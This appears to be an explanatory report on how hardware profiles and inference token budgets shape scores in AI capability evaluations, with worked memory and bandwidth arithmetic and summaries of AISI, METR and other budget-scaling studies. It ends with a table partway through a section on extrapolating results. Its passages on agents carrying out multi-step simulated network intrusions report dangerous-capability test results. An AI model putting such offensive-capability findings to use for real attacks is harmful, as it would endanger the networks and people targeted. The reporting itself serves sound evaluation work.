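# How Hardware Constraints Shape the Capabilities Measured in AI Evaluations

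## How does hardware limit what an AI system can compute?

A language model is a program that continues text. Training produces a long list of numbers, called parameters, and the model has to combine billions of them with the text so far to write even one word. The hardware has to store the parameters, fetch them and do the multiplications. Large models run on groups of accelerators, which are chips that carry out many multiplications at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU.

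An AI evaluation tests what a model can do. Some evaluations measure useful skills such as programming. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Evaluators usually publish one score under the model's name, but they never test a model by itself. Each test also has a hardware profile, which consists of the chips, memory and numerical precision used to run the model, the time or token limits on each attempt, and often a second computer for the model to work on (the work computer).

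### How a model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides this work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token becomes input for the next, so the model must generate them in order, however large the data centre.

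The model stores some intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it has processed so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text at every step. This store, the key-value cache, grows with every token the model reads or writes. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

The hardware needs enough memory for the parameters and the cache, enough arithmetic operations per second, and enough memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which bytes travel from memory to the arithmetic units.

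### Memory for the parameters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a convenient example because it is an open-weight model: anyone with enough hardware can download its parameters and run it. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives its size as 1.6 trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter that comes to 1.6 terabytes, and at 4 bits to 0.8 terabytes. The H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory according to NVIDIA, its maker. Hence:

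- at 8 bits, 1,600 ÷ 141 = 11.3, so at least 12 chips;
- at 4 bits, 800 ÷ 141 = 5.7, so at least 6 chips.

Neither count sets aside room for the cache. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits is called quantization, and whether it makes the model less capable has to be tested.

The rule of thumb is one chip too low for the real files. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a setup guide for a widely used program that runs models, lists the first released version at about 865 gigabytes on disk and elsewhere gives about 960. Both figures exceed the estimated 800 because DeepSeek stores most parameters outside the so-called experts at 8 bits rather than 4. A file of either size would need seven H200s. The guide recommends eight, which hold 1,128 gigabytes in total and leave space for the cache.

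DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. The technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Pro* list 384 experts, six of which process any given token, plus one that every token uses. Only 49 billion parameters, about 3 percent, are therefore active per token, which makes the model fairly cheap to run for its size. But the next token may need different experts, so a fast system keeps all of them in memory. As Ma and Patterson point out, memory capacity sets the minimum hardware for holding a model. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore require very expensive hardware even when its price per token is low.

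### Memory for the text so far

The cache follows a simple formula for the common type of model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The memory a model needs to store keys and values for each token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number, where the 2 counts the key and the value. Layers are the model's successive processing stages, heads are parallel units within a layer that use information from earlier text, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores per key or value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A text of 130,000 tokens then takes about 43 gigabytes.

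These are the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the head dimension of 128. *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from the storage vendor MinIO, confirms the calculation. It uses the model's configuration file to derive the same 327,680 bytes per token, and 40 gibibytes (43 gigabytes) for 131,072 tokens.

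For comparison, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026). One long conversation therefore needs more memory than the 4-bit model. *PackKV* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with 14 gigabytes of weights needs a 50-gigabyte cache for 100,000 tokens, and warns that the cache can prevent the model from running on small hardware.

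Designers have found ways to shrink this cache. In Llama 3.1 70B, 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Without the sharing, the cache would be eight times as large. DeepSeek went further by compressing the stored entries. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at one million tokens, the model's cache is about 2 percent of the size a conventional design with 8 key-value heads would need. The formula above therefore overestimates DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache by a factor of about fifty.

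### Arithmetic and bandwidth

Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore uses about 98 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 70B uses 140 billion, despite having 23 times fewer total parameters, because it has no experts and uses every parameter for every token. This estimate excludes attention over earlier tokens, which takes little computation for a short text but can take most of it for a very long one.

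According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a single H200 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so the chip has enough compute for about 14,000 tokens per second. Memory bandwidth keeps it far below that rate when it serves a single user. At 8 bits per parameter, the model occupies 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for every new token. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 69 tokens per second.

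Engineers express this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states as

attainable operations per second = min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B its bandwidth, and I the number of operations that the program performs for each byte it reads. An H200 needs an I of about 412 to keep its arithmetic units busy (1,979 ÷ 4.8). Decoding for one user at 8 bits supplies an I of 2. The chip then works at about half a percent of its peak, which agrees with the remark in *LLaMCAT* (2025) that the use of a GPU's compute units during decode can fall below 1 percent.

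Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because one pass over the parameters can produce a token for each of them. About 200 simultaneous requests would fully occupy the H200's arithmetic units for this part of the work. But each request also needs its own cache, and memory limits how many caches fit. After loading Llama 3.1 70B at 8 bits, the chip has 71 gigabytes left, which is enough for one session of 130,000 tokens but not two. *FlashAccel* (2026) reports the same limit with a smaller model: an H100, the predecessor of the H200, could handle fewer than eight requests at a time with a model of 32 billion parameters. Long sessions are also slower, since the chip has to read the cache as well as the parameters for each token. At 130,000 tokens, the maximum speed in the example drops from 69 tokens per second to about 42.

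The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic rate, but the H200 has 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more bandwidth, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of memory. If arithmetic were the limit, the two would run language models equally fast. NVIDIA advertises 1.9 times faster inference on the H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model. This is the seller's own figure, but the roofline model also predicts that the H200 would be faster. The speedup probably exceeds the 43 percent increase in bandwidth because more memory also allows more requests at once.

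Eight H200s have eight times the memory bandwidth of one, but they don't run a model eight times as fast, because they have to exchange results within every layer and even a short message takes time to arrive. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* accounts for this delay and derives rough rules for how fast a conventional model can run. Speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so doubling every chip's bandwidth makes a model about 26 percent faster, and a model four times as large runs half as fast. If bandwidth were the only limit, eight H200s could generate at least 780 tokens per second for one user of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. NVIDIA claims a little over 150 per user on a GB200 NVL72, a newer system of 72 GPUs, though such a system would normally serve many users at once.

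### What the limits do to a test run

Hardware limits what a model can do mostly by making answers take more time and money, and a test always has a limit on both. It rarely makes an answer impossible to compute. A machine could keep the model's parameters in slow storage and fetch them as needed. Ma and Patterson list a flash card that holds 4,096 gigabytes, enough for all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and delivers 4 gigabytes per second. Reading the active parameters at 4 bits would take about six seconds for each token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, would take about 17 hours. At the same numerical precision, it could be the same answer that a data centre gives in a few minutes.

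The inference budget limits how much computation a model may use on one attempt at a task. Evaluators usually cap it in tokens, turns, hours or dollars. In one hour, a model produces about 150,000 tokens at 42 tokens per second, and 540,000 at 150 per second. Chip speed can therefore affect the score under a time limit, but not under a token limit, as long as the model can use its whole allowance. How much scores rise with more tokens varies by task and has to be measured.

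Limited memory can also cut an attempt short. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million tokens, but vLLM caps it at 800,000 on a machine with eight H200s to leave room for the cache. The model's most thorough reasoning mode needs a window of at least 393,216 tokens, or the software may cut it off before it finishes. An evaluator who sets a smaller window because they have less memory could record a failure on a problem the model was still solving. Even a window that fits in memory may be too slow to be practical. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a guide to a later version, says that with a million tokens of input, the first token of the answer takes minutes to appear.

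### The hardware lottery

Hardware also affects which models exist. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, the family of methods that includes language models. Researchers had the central training algorithm by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988, but ordinary processors handled the necessary multiplications badly. Neural networks became widely accepted only after researchers adopted GPUs, which were developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

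Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish what would have happened with other chips, since nobody can rerun history. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the field may be neglecting text diffusion, a method that drafts all tokens at once and then refines them, for lack of efficient hardware. Yet Ma and Patterson find that diffusion mainly demands more arithmetic, which they consider relatively easy to supply. If they are right, hardware is a weak explanation for the neglect. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can in turn shape chip design, and the DeepSeek report does include a list of requests to hardware makers.

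Hardware limits influence which model designs developers choose. Meta reduced the number of key-value heads in Llama 3 to save memory and time, and DeepSeek compressed its key-value cache for similar reasons. Evaluators can only test the models that result from such choices, so their scores can't show whether another approach would do well on chips that nobody has built.

### Three places where hardware enters a test

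The most obvious hardware limits come from the chips that run the model, which the arithmetic above is about. They determine how fast the model generates tokens, how long its context can be and which numerical formats are practical. When an evaluator uses a model through a company's online service, the company chooses the chips and may not say which they are.

When an evaluation tests an agent, the computer that runs the agent's commands can also limit the result. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and seeing the results before its next step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes on its commands, manages its memory and controls when it stops. If a run is about to outgrow the context window, the scaffold can use context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer with its own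 processors, memory and disk. An agent may write a good program and still fail because the sandbox has too little memory to run it, a problem that faster chips for the model would not fix.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is ultimately about what a criminal, a foreign government or the model's own developer could do with the model, which depends on the hardware available to them. They may have much less hardware than the evaluator had, or much more. For a closed model, they depend on the machines of the company that serves it, but they can run an open-weight model on a wide range of hardware. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on H20s, weaker GPUs that cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives the command for running the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a workstation with a single GPU.

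### The score as a function of the setup

One line is enough to write all this down:

S = f(M, T, A, H)

S is the expected score, M the model, T the set of tasks, A the scaffold and H the hardware profile. When evaluators publish a score, they usually name the model and tasks in the headline and put the scaffold and hardware profile in an appendix, if they report them at all.

A government test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates the full expression. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model in April 2026 on cloud H200s and B200s, with a standard scaffold for the agent tasks. It allowed one million tokens per attempt on two benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, with different kinds of token weighted differently. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, which CAISI thinks is probably due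 to differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. On that explanation, M and T were the same but A and H differed. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing the developer's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but a question-and-answer test provides little evidence about whether a sandbox or a token cap is limiting an agent.

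When two scores for one model disagree, the formula helps to explain why. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs with identical M, T, A and H will differ. Averaging over more runs reduces this random variation, but it does not correct a systematic underestimate, which occurs when a poor scaffold or a tight budget holds the model below what it can do. Correcting that requires elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, budget or further training.

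Two different scores for the same model can both be correct. If a model fails with one GPU in the sandbox and succeeds with a hundred, each result is correct for the hardware used, and the only question is which hardware resembles the situation that matters for risk. Similarly, a cap of 500,000 tokens may underestimate the most that a model can do, but it may well be too generous for estimating what a person with a single workstation could get out of the model in a day, since 5 tokens per second yields 432,000 tokens a day.

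## How much does a larger inference budget raise a measured score?

A cap on tokens keeps a test affordable, but every attempt that is unfinished at the cap counts as a failure. Evaluators can find out how many failures the cap causes by letting a model run far longer than usual and recording when each success occurs. They can then plot the score against the inference budget to get a capability curve instead of a single score.

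The most detailed curves come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define them as follows. Let s be the best score that an attempt ever reaches, and κ the number of tokens it has used when it first gets there. At a budget of t tokens, the attempt counts as

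S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of S(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, succeeds after 2, 6 and 40 million tokens, and fails twice. Its curve stands at 20 percent at 5 million tokens, 40 percent at 10 million and 60 percent at 50 million. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would publish 40 percent.

A plateau is the part of the curve where more budget no longer noticeably raises the score. If the curve is still rising at the cap, evaluators usually treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. The curve can never fall because each attempt keeps its best score, so it doesn't show when a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

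### Hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, a larger inference budget usually did little to raise scores on hacking tasks, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this changed with the models released around November 2025.

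AISI did the work with Irregular, an AI security company. Each tested older and newer models on part of its own private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's loop). AISI used context compaction to keep the long runs going, and Irregular used a similar method. According to AISI, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

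About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved by 50 million. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5 percent of tasks at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. Because each such gain requires doubling the budget, another 5.4 points would take an extra 50 million tokens per attempt, and the next 5.4 would take an extra 100 million.

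Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. AISI ran both with the same type of scaffold, so the difference probably comes from the models, although AISI could not measure how much the scaffold contributed. It also warns that it made too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, so the 8 percent is only a rough sign that late successes are common enough to matter.

### The Last Ones

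Many of these exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time by having the model break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones.

In The Last Ones, the agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company network. It works from a computer with standard hacking tools. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software, and most steps depend on earlier ones. The full attack has 32 steps, and the score is the number completed.

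Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. At 10 million tokens, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the researchers saw no plateau. A 59 percent improvement on 9.8 steps would be 15.6 steps. The operator could get this improvement by paying for more tokens, without any particular technical skill.

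The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Folkerts and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the step count overstates how much of the work the model had done. On a second range, which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

Later models finished The Last Ones. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI's report that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which estimates that the range takes a human roughly 20 hours, reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks by a model that succeeds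 more often than not with a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues analysed runs of up to 100 million tokens by five models. Three were still improving at the end, but the oldest and the newest had plateaued. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps, so it had less left to gain.

### Five more benchmarks under one protocol

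Hacking might be a special case. In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of test on five benchmarks from other fields:

- TerminalBench, a set of tasks to carry out at a computer's command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for repairs to real software;
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems;
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), difficult questions from many academic subjects;
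- HealthBench, medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tested on all five benchmarks. The study also used existing data from two others, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models, the newest from April 2026.

In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task, all with the same simple scaffold. In five attempts, the model could submit up to 999 answers but learned only that the software had saved each one. In the other five, it also learned whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and a correct answer ended the attempt. A separate program stopped models that had submitted three equivalent answers in a row. With 398 tasks, the design called for almost 24,000 attempts.

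The table gives the average gain between the largest budget that published evaluations typically allow and the largest budget in the study. The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
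| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose almost as steeply with budget as FrontierMath scores, but the total gain was small because the budget grew by only 37 percent, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores were flat in both slope and total gain.

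The two largest gains are also the least certain. McFadyen and colleagues report margins of ±11.0 points for the FrontierMath gain and ±10.4 for the HLE gain, so neither average reliably predicts a particular model's gain. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points.

### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25 percent on software tasks

AISI says in its blog post that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. The benchmarks are TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which gained 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table.

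The starting budgets explain most of the difference. AISI starts at 1 million tokens, near the low end of what published evaluations allow, while the table starts from the high end. For SWE-Bench Pro, AISI's figure covers 1 to 10 million tokens and the table covers 16 to 30 million, so the ranges do not overlap. Both results fit a curve that rises quickly over the first several million tokens and slowly after that. An exact comparison is impossible because AISI does not specify whether the 25 percent means percentage points or a relative increase.

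Which figure matters depends on how many tokens evaluators allow, and that is hard to establish. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time, from 10 minutes for some tasks to 3.3 hours for the longest. To convert these limits to tokens, McFadyen and colleagues looked up how many tokens their own runs had used by the time each limit would have expired, which gave 7.3 million for 3.3 hours. This conversion depends on how fast the model was running.

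The median time limit on TerminalBench is only 15 minutes, so for most tasks a standard test would permit far fewer than 7.3 million tokens. The gain of 1.3 points therefore probably understates how many points models lose under a typical test's limit. The blog post's starting point of 1 million tokens is closer to ordinary practice on this benchmark.

### Measuring whether a curve has flattened

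To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its growth rate at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

y is the score in percent. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to points per tenfold increase. A model that scores 60 percent at 5 million tokens and 62 percent at 10 million has a growth rate of 2 ÷ 0.301 ≈ 6.6. The researchers describe the remaining growth as weak when the rate is below 1 point per tenfold increase.

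By this standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the largest budget. All six levelled off on HealthBench before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On HLE without feedback, five of six models levelled off, but only after the typical budget.

However, the threshold of one point per tenfold increase is low, equal to 0.3 points over the last doubling. Each model made 355 attempts on the capture-the-flag tasks, so two successes in that doubling are enough to count as continued growth. On TerminalBench, with 860 attempts per model, three are enough. The measure can help spot a curve that might still be rising, but a "still rising" result can rest on very few runs and may reflect a gain too small to matter.

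### What newer models do with the extra tokens

A model can score higher with a larger budget by solving new tasks or by solving the same tasks more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues separate these effects with three measures. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve one of them.

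Reach increased from older to newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis. The Last Ones was left out because it is a single task. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers estimate that the chance of a capture-the-flag task being within reach was 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was only 3.5 points. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

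Token efficiency improved on four benchmarks and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or HLE. The largest reduction was on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter of the oldest model's tokens. Part of that reduction arises because the models solved different sets of tasks. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40 percent as many tokens as the oldest.

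AISI concludes in its blog post that newer models gain more from additional budget, but the paper supports this only for some kinds of task. Newer models' scores rose clearly more steeply with budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little relation between release date and steepness on the other three benchmarks. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

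Where the curves do get steeper, a fixed cap affects comparisons between models as well as their scores, because two models can score similarly at a small budget and very differently at a large one.

### Why checkable tasks gain most

AISI finds the largest gains where an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. An agent that tries to break into a computer can see whether it got in. A failed attempt uses tokens, but the agent learns from it. In a HealthBench conversation, by contrast, the model writes medical advice and gets no feedback on whether the advice is good.

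SWE-Bench Pro fits this explanation poorly, because its agents can run code too. Without feedback, 92 percent of its attempts stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 8 percent because the tokens ran out, which may explain why raising the token cap did little. On TerminalBench, where scores kept rising, 34 percent of the attempts without feedback used up their tokens. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore specific to these models in this scaffold, and a scaffold that made them try other approaches might produce a different curve.

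On HLE, by contrast, scores rose a lot even though the questions came without tools for checking an answer. The evaluator did much of the checking instead. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the evaluator told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Models typically made about a dozen short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could have solved them by elimination.

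### How much feedback inflates the curves

A person who asks a model an HLE question usually has no answer key, so the 8.3-point gain without feedback is a better guide for them than the 15.5-point gain with it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain beyond typical budgets is almost the same with and without feedback, so telling the model whether it was right cannot explain the rise there.

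Even the runs without feedback depend on an answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. A user who receives five different answers may not know which to believe. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small trial, a language model that picked the best of the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

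The hacking data include only runs in which the model learned whether it had succeeded, so they can't be used to measure the effect of that feedback directly. The effect is probably small, because an intruder who has copied a database knows it without being told. Feedback could matter more for a laboratory procedure whose outcome takes days to appear, but none of the AISI studies tested one. The studies provide strong evidence that large budgets reveal dangerous capabilities in hacking, but little evidence about biology.

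### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, in ten independent attempts of 1 million each. A long attempt lets the model build on earlier work, while several short ones give it fresh starts if it has taken a wrong approach.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two using pass@k, in which they divided a fixed total budget among k attempts and counted a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. At the largest budgets, going from one attempt to ten raised the average success rate from 41.7 to 60.6 percent on HLE and from 50.1 to 78.4 percent on HealthBench. The increase was 6.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on each of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

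Ten short attempts started to beat one long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE. This took at least 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and at least 9 million on FrontierMath, because repeating an attempt doesn't help if each one is too short to finish the work. Newer models benefited less from parallel attempts, and three of them did better with one long run on FrontierMath.

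Some of the 28-point increase on HealthBench is probably an artefact of grading errors. The model that graded the answers often disagreed with stronger graders, and its errors were about as likely to be too generous as too harsh. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out on average, which is true of an average score but not of pass@10, which counts a success if any of ten attempts passes. One generous error can turn a failure into a success, while a harsh error often makes no difference. The HLE result is much more reliable, since the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers in a check.

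*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a stronger advantage for fresh starts on open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer and whose solutions vary in quality. It measured how solutions' Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, changed with the number of tokens used. Agents improved quickly at first, then slowed until they did worse than independent attempts with the same total budget. Human contestants in past competitions kept improving at an increasing rate. A single long run can therefore plateau at a budget that would still produce gains if the evaluator divided it among independent attempts.

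### Open problems in mathematics

All the benchmarks above consist of tasks that somebody knows how to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, solved two, and four other models solved none.

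This run gives scores at two budgets because the testers metered its spending at the wrong prices. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so they used those of an older model. The real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that hit the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less, excluding one of the three, which cost $405. The score is therefore 2 of 68 at $300 and 3 of 68 at around $550. The correction is imperfect because the model could see its remaining budget, calculated at the older model's prices, and may have paced its work accordingly.

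The testers then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied agent setups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the problems at least once across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. It puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, or $300 per problem. At Astra's actual prices, that run comes to about $37,000.

The larger budget does not fully explain the three additional solutions. Each cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the official limit. But Astra solved problem 548 for $363, and it had that much available in the first run, when it failed, so chance or the changed setup must explain the difference. Problem 571 cost $617, more than the first run allowed. Astra solved each of these two problems in one of three attempts, whereas it solved the two problems from the official score every time it tried.

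Spending more did not help with most of the remaining problems. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of them and solved none. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least five of the 17 must be problems that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, so its failures did not mean a problem was unsolvable. Because these solutions came from outside the benchmark's protocol, they do not show what Astra would have done with a larger budget.

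### When more tokens do not help

METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, found little benefit from a larger budget on its software tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in the company's coding scaffold, Claude Code. Performance had not clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens per attempt, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, barely changed.

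This is a preliminary result for one model, but it weakens the common inference that a score still rising at the cap would rise further under a higher cap. METR told the agent how many tokens it had left, and notes that an agent running short may hurry to submit its work, which produces a late rise whatever the cap is. Conversely, if evaluators read the score at 1 million tokens from a run with a cap of 10 million, they may underestimate a model that would have worked faster under a tighter limit. Separate runs at each budget would avoid both errors but cost more.

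AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings on hacking extend to all software engineering. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro also supports this doubt. But software tasks vary. AISI also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not.

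Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find when this happens. They counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2 percent and the confidence intervals did not overlap, and they found such declines on some tasks. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as models reasoned for longer, so the problem does not appear to be general.

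Gema and colleagues varied how long a model reasons, while most of AISI's agents could use tools and test their work along the way. AISI's curves could not have shown a decline, because AISI scored the best answer from each attempt. HealthBench scores dropped when McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, which suggests that such losses do occur in ordinary benchmarks. To detect them, an evaluator has to score the model's final answer.

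## Can a result at one budget be carried over to a larger one?

A full capability curve is expensive because the evaluator has to let every attempt run to the end of the largest budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes an evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 26.75 billion tokens for one model. AISI paid an average of about $10 per run on its hacking tasks under the same limit, and at that rate the evaluation would cost about $5,000. A limit of a billion tokens might cost twenty times as much, and each new model needs its own test. AISI suggests that evaluators may need ways to estimate the result of a long run from shorter, cheaper ones.

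### Equal gains for each doubling

The simplest method extends the log-linear rule from AISI's hacking tests to larger budgets:

score = a + b × log₂(tokens)

In AISI's example, the gain per doubling, b, is about 5.4 points. The rule cannot hold at every budget, because it gives a negative score below about 1 million tokens and a score above 100 percent beyond roughly 410 billion. The real curve has to bend somewhere between those budgets.

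The bend can matter long before the score gets near 100 percent. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens towards 0 and 100, can pass through the same two points as the straight line (5 percent at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million). The two then predict quite different results:

| Budget (tokens) | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 17% | 13% |
| 50 million | 30% | 30% |
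| 100 million | 35% | 40% |
| 500 million | 48% | 66% |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | 78% |

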